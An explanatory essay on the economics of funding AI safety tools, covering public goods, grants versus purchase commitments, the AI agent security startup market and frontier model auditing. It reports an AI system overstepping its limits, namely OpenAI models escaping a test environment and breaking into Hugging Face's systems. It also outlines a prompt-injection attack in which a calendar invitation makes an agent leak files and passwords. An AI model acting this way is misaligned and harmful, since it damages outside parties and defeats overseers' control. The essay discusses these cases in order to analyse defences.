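# Whether markets will pay for AI safety and defensive tools without pull mechanisms

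## Why some protection is easy to sell and some is not

AI safety tools are products and methods that make artificial intelligence systems less likely to cause harm, such as filters that block dangerous requests to a chatbot and pre-release tests of what a model can do. Defensive tools protect people from harm that others do with AI, such as automated break-ins to computer systems or faked video. Companies, universities, charities and governments all build these tools. A company can fund the work by selling a tool to customers. A government or charity can pay the builders up front, or promise to buy the tool once it works.

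Which of these routes can work depends on who gains from the tool and whether they pay for it. Investors have begun to put venture capital (money for young companies in return for shares) into firms that sell AI safety, on the theory that ordinary sales will support them. Most of the relevant economics predates the current AI industry, and much of it comes from work on vaccines, energy and research funding.

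### Public goods, spillovers and captured benefit

Economists call a good excludable if a seller can keep it from people who do not pay, and rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give an international example of each combination. An oil reserve is both rivalrous and excludable, which makes it a private good. A satellite network is excludable but non-rivalrous, which makes it a "club good". Ocean fish stocks are rivalrous but not easily excludable. A stable climate is a public good because people benefit whether or not they pay, and one person's benefit does not reduce anyone else's.

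Most commercial software is a club good. Copying it costs almost nothing, but sellers can build a business on it because a password keeps non-payers out. A product is harder to sell when the seller cannot exclude people who don't pay.

An ordinary sale may help or hurt people who took no part in it. Economists call these effects spillovers. For example, a hospital that buys protection for its patient records also protects its patients. The captured benefit is the part of a product's total benefit that the seller turns into revenue, and it can be very small. In Statecraft's interview *How to Shape a Market*, the economist Chris Snyder put the value to society of a course of COVID-19 vaccine at roughly $6,000. The most expensive vaccines sold for about $60 a course, so their sellers captured around 1% of the benefit.

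AI tools fall along a scale between the private and the public end:

| Tool | Who benefits | Can the seller shut out people who do not pay? |
|---|---|---|
| A filter on one company's chatbot | Mainly that company and its users | Yes |
| Misuse monitoring inside a widely used AI model | The developer, its customers, and anyone whom misuse would hurt | Customers yes, bystanders no |
| A published method for catching deception in AI models | Every developer who reads it, and the public | No, once it is out |
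| A patch to free software | Everyone who runs the software | No |
| A public warning of a disease outbreak | Everyone who might catch the disease | No |

A tool's place on this scale depends partly on what its inventor chooses to do with it. The inventor of a method for catching deception could keep it secret and sell access, which would raise revenue but protect fewer people. Blomquist and colleagues note that patents and other intellectual property rights can restrict safety knowledge for a time, although findings in the field have tended to spread through open papers and open-source code. The inputs to that research, such as computing power, money and skilled people, are rivalrous and excludable. Blomquist and colleagues also raise, but don't resolve, the case of a safety measure that a firm can sell privately but whose failure would hurt everyone.

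A public good may need no outside funding if one actor gains more from it than it costs. That actor may pay for all of it and let everyone else benefit for free. The economist Mancur Olson described groups with such a member as "privileged" in 1965, and Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to powerful states that might supply AI safety for their own reasons. A large software company whose products depend on a free library may likewise gain enough from a repair to pay for it, even though its rivals also benefit.

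### Two views of who will pay

People who work on AI safety disagree about where most of it sits on the scale.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence review guided by more than 100 experts, counts market failure among the main obstacles to managing AI risk. Companies have less reason to prevent a harm when it is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. One of the report's examples is sexual imagery of a real person generated without their consent, which harms the victim in a way the product's price doesn't reflect. Competition further weakens the incentive to prevent harm, because a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Lawsuits could make companies pay for some of the harm, but developers, application builders and users share responsibility for what an AI system does, and the law is unsettled on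 how to divide it.

Blomquist and colleagues also point to free riding, in which each company is tempted to rely on safety work that others fund. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a similar result in a formal model, where a language model supplier may underinvest because it is not fully compensated for the value its safety work creates. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, concedes in its foreword to *The Launch Sequence* that leading AI labs have some incentive to prevent misuse, but warns that the risk to the public could far exceed that incentive.

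Most of this is reasoning from incentives, and little of it has been measured. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that several leading developers have adopted common safety measures without being legally required to. However, there is little evidence on how well those measures work over time.

The opposing view is that customers want safety and will pay for it as they do for any other product quality. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Geoff Ralston points to cybersecurity, which he describes as a $300 billion industry that makes the internet economy possible. He has a financial interest in this claim because he runs the Safe AI Fund, a venture fund. The fund has backed a firm that proves where an AI computation takes place and another that develops insurance standards for AI agents. BlueDot Impact's *AI safety needs startups* similarly argues that a startup inside the AI supply chain can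 deliver safety to users as a product feature, and that venture capital is far more plentiful than philanthropy.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the easiest example for this side to cite. "Businesses value trust and reliability," its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*. A manager at the software company Salesforce said that its customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it closer to Anthropic because they thought Claude more secure. This is evidence of demand for safety, but Kahn also reports that Claude won business customers largely by performing better at their tasks, coding above all. Two months later, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported Amodei saying that the company was under enormous commercial pressure and that its safety work made this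 harder, which suggests that customers do not cover the full cost of that work.

The two camps are partly talking about different harms. Kahn lists three outputs that guardrails on Claude help to prevent: company secrets, hate speech and instructions for a biological weapon. A leaked secret hurts the customer directly and hate speech from its chatbot embarrasses it, but a biological weapon would hurt mostly people who have never dealt with the customer. One product can carry all three protections, so a private sale can deliver some public safety. But the customer has no reason from the sale itself to pay extra for protection against biological weapons. A bank comparing two filters, for example, will look closely at how they handle account data and may never ask about virology.

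Blomquist and colleagues observe that some safety work, such as improving reliability, also makes a model more capable. This overlap also helps the optimists' case, because developers have a strong commercial reason to pay for such work. They have much less reason to pay for an accident response plan or a shutdown mechanism, which a customer may never see in use. Ralston says that the gravest dangers, including misaligned AI systems that threaten human survival, probably need public investment and international cooperation rather than sales alone.

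### The investment test

A firm builds a tool if *pR* > *C*, where *p* is the probability that the tool works, *R* is the revenue the firm would then capture after running costs, and *C* is the cost of development. Society gains if *pB* > *C*, where *B* is the benefit to everyone if the tool works. A tool that meets the second condition but not the first is worth having, but no firm will build it for the money.

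An imaginary startup wants to build a detector for hidden instructions, which are text that an attacker plants on a web page so that an AI agent reading the page obeys the attacker instead of its owner. All the numbers in this example are invented. Development costs $20 million, and the detector has a 40% chance of working. If it works, the total benefit is $200 million, because whenever a customer catches an attack, the planted text is removed, which also protects agents whose owners bought nothing. Customers pay only for their own protection, so the startup would keep $30 million.

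The expected benefit to society is 0.4 × $200 million, or $80 million, against a cost of $20 million. But the startup's expected revenue is only 0.4 × $30 million, or $12 million. It would lose $8 million on average, so it does not build the tool.

To break even, the startup would need $50 million in revenue if the detector worked. That is a quarter of the total benefit, and the startup captures only 15%. A smaller share can be enough when the total benefit is larger. If the attacks did ten times as much damage and the startup captured only 5% of the benefit, it would earn $100 million on success and would go ahead. A vaccine maker can do well on 1% for roughly the same reason.

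Venture funds apply a harsher test because a few of their investments must make up for the rest. A fund that puts $5 million into each of twenty startups might aim to return three times its $100 million. If ten startups return nothing and eight return only what they cost, $40 million in all, the last two must bring in $260 million, or 26 times the money invested in them. Since the fund cannot tell in advance which two they will be, it asks whether each candidate could grow that big. A detector with steady, modest sales would fail this test even if it passed the ordinary one.

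This appetite for long shots suits AI safety less well than some people think. *There should be more alignment driven startups*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum (a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend), includes the argument that the biggest opportunities are often the least likely to succeed and that startups are the best vehicle for them. A reply there correctly objects that a higher chance of success still raises expected value, so long odds are not attractive in themselves. A second problem is that a fund accepts long odds for the sake of a huge payoff, and in that payoff it counts only captured revenue, not benefits to strangers.

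### What a grant changes and what a promise changes

Outside funders can reduce the cost of the work or increase the reward for it. Push funding, such as a grant, pays towards the cost before any result exists. A pull mechanism is a promise to pay for a result once someone delivers it. The Market Shaping Accelerator's *MSA Innovation Challenge 2023* summarises the difference as paying for inputs versus paying for outputs. Snyder points out in the Statecraft interview that the ordinary market is the most familiar form of pull, since whoever invents a much better car battery can expect many buyers. A prize or purchase commitment adds to a market reward that is too small.

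The three cases below use the same invented detector: the startup gets no help, a $10 million grant, or a promise of an extra $25 million for detectors that work.

| | No help | $10m grant | $25m promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup's own cost | $20m | $10m | $20m |
| Its revenue if the detector works | $30m | $30m | $55m |
| Expected revenue (40% chance) | $12m | $12m | $22m |
| Expected profit | −$8m | +$2m | +$2m |
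| Funder pays if the detector works | $0 | $10m | $25m |
| Funder pays if it fails | $0 | $10m | $0 |

Either form of help gets the startup to try building the detector, at an expected cost to the funder of $10 million. If the work fails, as it does six times in ten, the funder bears the loss under a grant, but the startup and its investors bear it under a promise. The promise therefore gives them a strong reason to drop a bad approach early and work hard on a good one.

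A promise also deters startups that are unlikely to succeed. A startup with only a 10% chance of success would expect $5.5 million in revenue under the promise and would stay away, whereas a grant that covered the full cost could easily attract it. But a startup with an 80% chance would expect $24 million from ordinary sales and would have built the detector anyway. The promise would give it another $20 million on average, while the grant would have wasted only $10 million. Sayed and Snyder formally study this trade-off in pull funding, which selects firms that are likelier to succeed but lets them collect more profit than they needed.

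Delay also weakens a promise. *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) stresses that firms must finance their own work until the payment arrives, which favours firms with patient investors when projects are long. An investor who wants 15% a year values a dollar due in five years at about 50 cents today. At that rate, the funder in the example would have to promise about twice as much for the same effect.

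Snyder, who co-wrote several of the papers in this literature, says openly that his group encourages people to consider pull funding. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes it as a supplement to grants and other direct support for research, not a replacement. An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy, or to top up the price of, any product that meets a stated standard, up to a fixed sum.

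### Market risk and technical risk

A project can fail because nobody can make the product work (technical risk) or because the product works but too few people pay for it (market risk). Purchase promises address market risk directly. They also reward a firm for taking on technical risk, but they do not make the science easier.

Clancy and colleagues use American fuel policy to illustrate how guaranteed demand can fix a market problem without fixing a technical one. A 2007 law required fuel suppliers to blend growing volumes of biofuel into their products, which guaranteed demand for two kinds of ethanol. Producers of corn ethanol already had a mature process, and they expanded steadily and met the required volumes through 2022. Ethanol from the fibrous parts of plants still needed scientific and engineering advances, and output fell so far short that regulators repeatedly cut the targets.

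Snyder gives a similar reason for the choice of the first vaccine to receive an advance market commitment. Malaria was the original candidate, but the science was very hard. He says that even if a commitment drew ten times as much investment and doubled the chance of a vaccine from 10% to 20%, the funders would still have nothing to show four times out of five. They instead chose pneumococcal disease, for which improved vaccines were already in late trials.

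The same is true of the invented detector. If its chance of working fell from 40% to 12%, the expected benefit to society would still be $24 million, just above the cost. But a funder would have to promise more than $136 million on top of ordinary sales to attract the startup. The money would probably be better spent on grants for basic research to raise the odds first.

Grants have the opposite weakness in that they do not produce customers. They reduce a firm's losses if the technology fails, and they can pay for exploration when nobody yet knows what a solution looks like. But a startup can use a grant to build a working tool and then close because the people the tool protects have no reason to buy it.

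### Hold-up

A startup may also decline to build a product that a buyer plainly wants. Once it has spent its $20 million, it cannot get the money back, so any price above the cost of supplying the detector is better than no sale. A powerful buyer can use this to force the price down, and a startup that expects this will not spend the $20 million. Economists call this problem hold-up. It is worst where there are few buyers, as there are for a tool that only the developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models of the moment) could use. In the vaccine market the pressure is often political, with governments and campaigners pushing for lower prices after the research is done.

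If the buyer commits to a binding price before the firm invests, much of the danger goes away. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) build their formal model of these commitments around that point in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*. But the promise has to be precise, because a buyer can escape a vague one by declaring that the product fell short. Clancy and colleagues contrast a promise to reward work on "pandemic preparedness" with one to reward a vaccine that is at least 75% effective against two genera of coronavirus. A court could enforce the second promise. They use AI safety as an example of a harder case, in which a government knows that AI systems pose risks but cannot say what a verifiably safe system would look like or how to test for one. A narrower target is easier to specify. For example, a funder could promise to pay for a detector that catches a stated share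 of planted instructions in a test that neither the funder nor the seller controls.

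## Security and monitoring products for companies that use AI

Companies already buy products much like the invented detector. On December 3, 2026, F5, a Seattle company that protects traffic between applications, said it would pay about $700 million for Zenity, a New York startup that guards its customers' AI agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using other software, such as an email account or a database, often with an employee's permissions. Otto (2026), in *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*, relays the company's example of an attack. An attacker hides an instruction in an ordinary calendar invitation, the agent reads and follows it, and files and passwords leak without anyone clicking on anything.

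The company that would lose the files is also the one that would pay to prevent the loss, so security for corporate AI is probably the best place to look for evidence that ordinary sales can fund safety.

### What the products do

Suppose a bank wants an agent to read staff email and book meetings. Before launch, it can pay a security firm to attack the agent. Software from the startup Dreadnode simulates break-ins using more than 100 tactics and ranks the weaknesses it finds, so the bank can fix the worst ones first. Another startup, Fiddler AI, tests different models and settings to find the least risky combination, and lets developers trace a bad output to the step that caused it. *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike, a large security company, is buying both.

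Other firms inspect the parts the bank uses to build the agent. HiddenLayer checks whether anyone has tampered with the underlying model, according to SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M* (2026). AIR Security looks for malicious instructions and excessive permissions in an agent's plugins, as Townsend reported in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (2026).

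Once the agent is running, a filter can read each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it goes out. Fiddler does this with its own models and says the check adds less than 80 milliseconds. But reading the traffic isn't enough when every request looks legitimate. In the calendar attack, the agent had permission for each step it took. Kunal Anand, F5's chief product officer, argues that a defender therefore has to know what the agent is supposed to be doing.

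Zenity's product records what each agent is for and what it can reach, then sets limits based on that record. For example, an agent that books meetings has no reason to open a password file, so the product can block the attempt. Zenity can enforce those limits only as far as the platform running the agent allows. F5 can block an agent's traffic on its way to other applications but has little information about the agent. The companies plan to combine these capabilities.

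Monitoring products also keep logs, so that after an accident the bank can find out which data the agent read and which tools it used. If the agent is still misbehaving, an administrator can use CrowdStrike's "kill switch" to shut it down, cut its network access and prevent it from restarting.

### Who buys, and which loss they avoid

The customers are mostly large organisations with a lot to lose. HiddenLayer announced in September 2026 that it had signed more than 50 new customers, including banks, insurers, securities brokers, airlines, drug companies and parts of the US defence and intelligence services. It also helps secure a leading AI developer's service with more than 700 million weekly users.

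Companies usually pay for these products from the security budget, although it is not always clear who owns it. Jonathan Care, an analyst at KuppingerCole, compares the field to the early market for fraud detection, when fraud fell between the payments, risk and IT teams and none of them owned the budget. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*, he advises founders to find a buyer with a budget line and show in numbers that the product reduces losses, saves analysts' time or resolves an audit finding.

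Besides theft, companies can suffer losses from mistakes made by their own AI agents. Huxiu's *管住AI，成了一门新生意* (roughly, "Keeping AI under control is now a business"; 2026) cites an engineer who builds agents as saying that models occasionally delete files or databases by mistake. Backups and tighter permissions usually contain the damage today, but a mistake would cost far more if the agent could make payments. Responding to incidents is also expensive. In March, the research company Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2028 half of companies' security incident response work would involve AI applications they had built for themselves.

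All of these losses appear in the customer's own accounts, so a security manager can justify spending money to prevent them without appealing to the public good.

### Revenue, forecasts and investors' money

Reports on this market often mix up what customers have paid, what analysts expect them to pay and what investors have put into the companies. Only customer payments are direct evidence of demand, and startups seldom publish those figures.

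HiddenLayer is a partial exception. The company says that its annual recurring revenue (subscription income at a yearly rate) grew more than tenfold in a year. Huxiu reports that it reached tens of millions of dollars, with over 90% of the growth coming from new customers. An earlier article by Pau and Muppidi found that corporate buyers had been slow to pay for the protection of AI models. HiddenLayer was then earning a little over $5 million a year and telling potential investors that it hoped to reach $10 million by December 2024 and $30 million a year later. If its revenue was still under $100 million after growing tenfold, it must have been under $10 million a year earlier, around September 2025. Assuming the two reports measure the same thing, HiddenLayer did find customers, but it reached $10 million at least nine months later than it had hoped.

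The neighbouring market for security and compliance software is larger. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Vanta, which sells this software, had passed $300 million in annual recurring revenue, triple the level of two years earlier. Fortune attributes part of this year's growth to employees using AI tools without their security team's knowledge. But companies buy Vanta's software for many kinds of compliance, so only some of that revenue counts as demand for AI safety.

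Only estimates are available for the market as a whole. In August, Gartner (2026) forecast spending on "securing AI" at $2.8 billion in 2026, $4.8 billion in 2027 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. The category covers tools that protect AI models, applications and employees' use of AI. It excludes security products that merely use AI, as Tarre explains in *Gartner sees securing AI market hit USD $4.8bn in 2027* (2026). Nearly half of the 2026 total is classed as "other", so it is hard to tell what customers are buying.

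Spending on securing AI is forecast to grow fast, but from a small base. Gartner (2025) had expected companies to spend $240 billion on all information security in 2026, so securing AI would make up a little over 1% of that. Ralston's comparison with cybersecurity therefore describes how large the market for AI safety might become, not how large it is now.

Investors have moved into AI security much faster than customers. In the third quarter of 2026, AI security accounted for more than one in three seed deals (a startup's first substantial investment round) in American cybersecurity, and most of those startups were working on agents, according to the investment firm DataTribe (Zorz, 2026, *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals*). That figure is a share of deals, not dollars. The total number of cybersecurity seed deals fell slightly for the second quarter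 in a row, which DataTribe says may be ordinary variation, while seed deals in the wider market reached their highest level in about three years.

A safety startup can raise its first funding on a promising idea, but it soon needs paying customers to raise more. DataTribe estimates that a strong Series A, the round after seed, now takes about $3 million in recurring revenue, up from a rule of thumb of $1 million a few years ago.

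The later rounds can be very large:

- Cyera, a data security company moving into agent security, raised $400 million in September, as Deutscher reported in *Cyera raises $400M more amid AI agent security push* (2026).
- Zenity raised $125 million in August, four months before its sale, according to Dina (2026), in *Zenity raises $125m to secure AI agents, not models*.
- Neo Security raised $100 million in July to build controls for companies' agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Neo Security bags $100M to build the secure control layer* (2026).
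- HiddenLayer raised $100 million in September.

These four rounds total $725 million, about a quarter of what Gartner expects all customers to spend on securing AI in the whole year.

### Why large companies buy the startups

Investors can make money even if a startup never becomes a big business, because a larger company may buy it. The imaginary venture fund described earlier needed $130 million from each of its two successes. A fund that owned a fifth of Zenity would get about $140 million from the sale to F5. CrowdStrike is reportedly paying $495 million for Fiddler and Dreadnode together, about four-fifths of it for Fiddler. In July, Cyera announced a $1 billion deal for Oasis Security, and Cisco and Check Point have also made purchases.

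AI developers are also buying security companies. In March, OpenAI agreed to acquire Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications. OpenAI did not disclose the price, but Promptfoo was reportedly valued at $86 million after a July 2025 funding round, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*. Anthropic bought Opaque Systems, which uses hardware to protect sensitive data while an AI system works on it, as Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* (2026).

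Care expects many of these tools to survive only as features of larger products. He says standalone detection of hidden instructions is "on borrowed time" because network gateways and the AI developers' own safeguards will absorb it. That would hurt the invented startup if it hoped to stay independent, though its customers might still get the protection. The developers are also becoming competitors. Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, report that OpenAI and Anthropic are making cyber-defence a line of business, and that one founder already uses AI models in place of some outside security consultants.

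F5 knows its customers well, and its $700 million purchase of Zenity is a serious bet that they will want to control their AI agents. But the price reflects expected future sales and doesn't show what Zenity's customers were paying.

### Why most Chinese companies do not yet pay

Huxiu found a very different market in China in September 2026. Liu Yan, founder of the AI security startup Hongdouye, said that many companies there had not yet used AI in their business, let alone budgeted for securing it. Companies that do use AI may still spend on other things first. The engineer compared security to preventive medicine, which everyone calls important but few people pay much for until they fall ill.

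Chinese startups also face two kinds of stronger competitors. AI developers such as Alibaba and Baidu build safeguards into their own models, and older security companies already have the customers and sales channels. Liu sees an opening in selling to companies that use several models, because a developer's safeguards protect only that developer's products. Her product is still in development, and she plans to patent methods that bigger companies will later need.

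The two insiders expect the market to grow quickly after a serious accident or a mandatory standard. Liu gives the example of portable phone chargers. Passengers in China could once take any charger on a plane, but safety certification gradually became compulsory. This is weak evidence about China as a whole, since it comes from only two interviews and Liu would benefit from a similar rule for AI. The research firm IDC is more optimistic about the longer run and forecasts Chinese AI security revenue of 34 billion yuan in 2030.

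Still, Liu's account fits the American evidence. Companies start paying once they have given agents access to something valuable, regardless of how dangerous AI might be to everyone else.

### The case for safety startups

Supporters of for-profit safety work cite more than current sales. BlueDot argues that revenue shows whether anyone wants the work, because a startup with a useless product soon finds out, while a research group can survive for years by persuading grantmakers. Selling also spreads a method quickly, since a company that would never read a research paper can buy the tool.

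BlueDot adds that companies other than the AI developers can run some safety checks. A card payment passes through a terminal, a processor, a card network and a bank, and each can check for fraud. A request to an AI application likewise passes through several companies' software before it is carried out. BlueDot also thinks governments can more easily require protection once companies can buy it.

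Ralston compares AI with air travel, where decades of work on safety made people willing to fly. Governments also imposed strict rules on airlines and aircraft makers, so the example is mixed. He asks whether safety companies can become profitable, lasting businesses and answers, "They must." That is more a hope than an argument, although the later sale of Zenity gives him a better example than he had at the time.

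The critics have several replies. The most basic is that customers buy protection for themselves.

### Who gains from one monitoring product

Suppose the bank installs the combined F5 and Zenity product, and it blocks the calendar attack. The effects spread well beyond the bank:

| Effect | Who gains or loses | Does the seller earn anything from it? |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker fails to steal the bank's files | The bank gains | Yes |
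| Account records stay private | The bank's customers gain | Partly, because the bank wants to keep their trust |
| Data from the attack improves the product | Other buyers gain | Yes, because the product becomes easier to sell |
| Researchers publish what they know about such attacks | Anyone who builds agents gains | Only through a better reputation |
| The attacker looks for an easier target | Companies without protection lose | No |

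Otto reports that F5 and Zenity plan to train Zenity's models on data from the traffic F5 sees. An attack on one customer would then help protect the others. This protection would be a club good, because companies that don't subscribe wouldn't benefit from it. Zenity's researchers also co-lead a public list of the top risks for AI agents, run by the software security organisation OWASP.

Firms have some choice over how much they give away. Promptfoo began as a free, open-source testing tool and later added a paid platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). HiddenLayer's research division holds 39 patents and has applied for 65 more, according to FinTech Global's *HiddenLayer bags $100m to guard enterprise AI agents*. In response to worries about secrecy, BlueDot argues that a private method is better than one nobody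 develops, and points out that Volvo gave away its patent on the three-point seat belt.

Spillovers don't necessarily prevent a sale. If a successful attack would cost the bank $2 million and its customers $3 million, and the chance of one is 5% a year, the monitor is worth $100,000 a year to the bank and $250,000 a year to the bank and its customers together. If it costs $80,000, the bank buys it and its customers benefit for free.

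Limits on what an agent may reach could also help prevent accidents in which nearly all the damage falls on strangers. Huxiu describes one from July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. But a typical customer will pay much less for protection against such accidents unless it expects to be blamed.

A customer who plans to misuse a model has even less reason to buy a monitor, so someone else, usually the developer, has to provide that protection. Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (2026) that in September Anthropic introduced a system for business customers that automatically monitors for misuse without retaining any of their data. The monitoring mostly protects people other than the customers, who benefit from the privacy.

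### Drift and hidden quality

A startup that follows its revenue may stop working on the risk it was founded to reduce. BlueDot concedes that many safety startups will drift into neighbouring markets or into making AI more capable. It defends some of this drift as a correction, since the founders may have been working on the wrong problem. A reader of its essay goes further and advises founders to enter the market through security, because companies already pay for it. The founders Dotan and colleagues interviewed had a similar view of AI risk.

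BlueDot's defence works where customers' losses are a good guide to everyone's losses. A startup that begins by studying deception in AI models and ends up selling a filter for leaked account numbers has found a real problem, but it can't learn from its sales whether deception mattered more.

Buyers also struggle to judge how well a filter works. The bank can measure a delay of 80 milliseconds, but it cannot easily count the attacks that a filter missed, because a successful attack may leave no trace. Dreadnode's 100 tactics measure effort, not how many real attackers the bank will stop. If two filters look equally good to buyers, the seller of the better one can't charge more for it and has little reason to spend money improving it.

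Some buyers leave the choice to resellers. One reseller, Presidio, tries to separate lasting products from narrow features, according to Alspach (2026) in *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)*. Presidio asks whether a startup solves a pressing problem for customers and offers something its rivals don't. These are sensible commercial questions, but a reseller can answer both without measuring how many attacks a product misses.

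Free testing tools help more, because the bank can use one to attack its own defences. TechInformed reported that Promptfoo, which OpenAI now owns, has said it will remain open source and keep supporting other companies' models. However, OpenAI also sells some of the models that people will want to test. Buyers would learn most from an independent test that published every product's failures. Any bank could read the results without paying, so no single bank has much reason to fund the test.

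## What AI developers will pay for: safer models and outside evaluation

A company that uses AI can also reduce its risk by starting with a safer model. The developer can train the model to make fewer mistakes before selling access to it, and the customer can train it further on its own data. Tsoy works out how much each will spend on this training if both care only about profit.

Tsoy's example is a group of competing travel agencies whose chatbots all run on one developer's language model. A chatbot might give a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency would then lose customers or pay a fine. The developer loses nothing directly, because Tsoy assumes that nobody holds it responsible. (Making the developer liable as well leads to similar results.) Events happen in four stages:

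1. The developer decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the developer over the fee for using it.
3. Each agency decides how much further safety training to pay for.
4. The agencies compete for customers, and each chooses how much to sell.

The developer knows that an agency will pay a higher fee for a model that causes fewer accidents, so it has some reason to invest in safety even though it bears none of the accident costs.

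### How much safety a customer buys

Tsoy measures safety training by the number of examples that go into it. An agency's cost per booking is

c = a + b/(n_eff)^β, where n_eff = k + (n + 1)^ρ.

The values below are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| c | The agency's cost per booking, including the cost of accidents | $40.60 or $40.30 |
| a | What a booking would cost with a perfectly trained model | $40 |
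| b | The size of the penalty for imperfect training | $6 |
| β | How quickly extra examples reduce that penalty | 0.5 |
| n | The number of safety examples the developer uses | 9,999 |
| ρ | How well the developer's examples carry over to the agency's work, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| k | The number of examples the agency adds | 0 or 300 |
| n_eff | The effective number of examples | 100 or 400 |

The "+ 1" stands for the model's safety before extra training. If the agency adds no examples, it has 10,000^0.5 = 100 effective examples, and a booking costs $40 + $6/100^0.5 = $40.60. If it adds 300 examples from its own customers' conversations, it has 400, and the cost falls to $40.30. Another 300 would save only 7 cents more per booking.

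Suppose each of the agency's examples costs $3, and each dollar it cuts from the cost of a booking raises its total profit by $8,000. The first 300 examples then cost $900 and bring in $2,400. According to Tsoy, an agency should stop at an effective number of (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where A is the $8,000 and λ is the $3. That number is exactly 400 here, so the agency buys only its 300 examples.

The agency buys less if the developer does more. If the developer supplies 39,999 examples, which count as 200, the agency buys only 200 and again stops at a total of 400. The developer's extra work saves the agency money, but the chatbot is no safer than before. Safety improves only once the developer does so much that the agencies stop buying examples.

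### Why the developer stops too early

Tsoy finds that competing customers generally spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profit. When an agency cuts its costs, some of its gain comes from bookings it takes from rivals, which add nothing to the industry's total gain. If there are ten agencies and their trips are moderately good substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), joint profit would be highest at about 160 effective examples, not 400.

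This is a problem more for the agencies' owners than for the public. Travellers gain from the lower prices that rivalry brings, and if their gains count too, the best number in the example is about 380. That figure still leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to travellers. But fiercer competition does not always improve safety, because it also reduces the profits that make the investment worthwhile.

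The developer has the opposite problem. Suppose it can generate examples for 3 cents each, and its bargaining power lets it keep 40% of what each agency gains from the model. It will stop at 39,999 examples, having spent about $1,200, and the ten agencies will spend $6,000 between them to reach 400. If the developer generated 159,999 examples instead, it would spend $4,800, the agencies would spend nothing, and the chatbots would be just as safe. Total spending would fall from $7,200 to $4,800, but the developer would have to spend another $3,600 to collect another $2,400 in fees.

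The agencies would be better off if they paid jointly for the extra training. Instead, each bargains alone, and only after the developer has spent the money. This is a mild form of hold-up, because the developer's past costs no longer affect the fee it can get.

The type of fee also affects investment in safety. A charge for each piece of text the model handles makes every booking more expensive, so the agencies sell less. A subscription avoids this, and Tsoy finds that with subscriptions the developer earns more and invests more in safety.

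Governments could increase safety in this model by setting a minimum standard for the developer or its customers, although a very strict standard might drive the developer out of the market. Larger fines for accidents would give customers more reason to invest. A subsidy to the developer would help with the bargaining problem, and governments could recover part of its cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

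### Everyday errors and catastrophes

Tsoy's results come from theory rather than data on company spending. The main analysis assumes only one developer, whereas real customers can switch between several. But the cost formula has a precedent in security economics, where Gordon and Loeb used the same form in 2002 to describe the risk of a break-in.

The most important limit, which Tsoy states plainly, is that the model covers "lower-impact errors", not catastrophes. A travel agency's chatbot gives bad advice about refunds often enough for the agency to notice the cost and for more training to reduce it predictably. Nobody can estimate the risk of a catastrophe from a long record of small failures, and most of the damage would fall on people who aren't the agency's customers, so the agency would count only its own share. Tsoy's work therefore supports the optimists on the faults that customers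 complain about, but it doesn't show whether anyone will pay to prevent a disaster.

### Who evaluates frontier models

Tsoy also assumes that a regulator can check perfectly whether a model meets the standard. In practice, developers do most of the checking themselves, and they have a commercial interest in releasing the model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information examine frontier AI developers. It describes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best work that outsiders do now. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but the technology for that doesn't exist yet.

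Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. The nonprofit METR, which studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, had between 21 and 50 staff. Apollo Research, which looks for deception by AI models, had 15 to 20. The UK government's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

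Developers benefit from outside evaluation. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But public agencies did that testing, and when OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, the arrangement was closer to barter than to a market.

Private evaluators are funded by a mix of donations and payments from developers. Evaluators usually work under confidential contracts, so the size of these payments is hard to determine, and a company could be earning a lot from developers without outsiders knowing. HiddenLayer has revenue in the tens of millions of dollars, but its customers include many other companies besides a leading AI developer, and it earns that revenue by protecting AI systems, not by telling the public whether a model is safe.

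### What payment does to independence

An evaluator that depends on a developer's money has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues use the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as a warning. Andersen audited the energy company Enron, whose fraud led to its collapse in 2001. Enron was paying Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting, so a hostile audit would have put both fees at risk.

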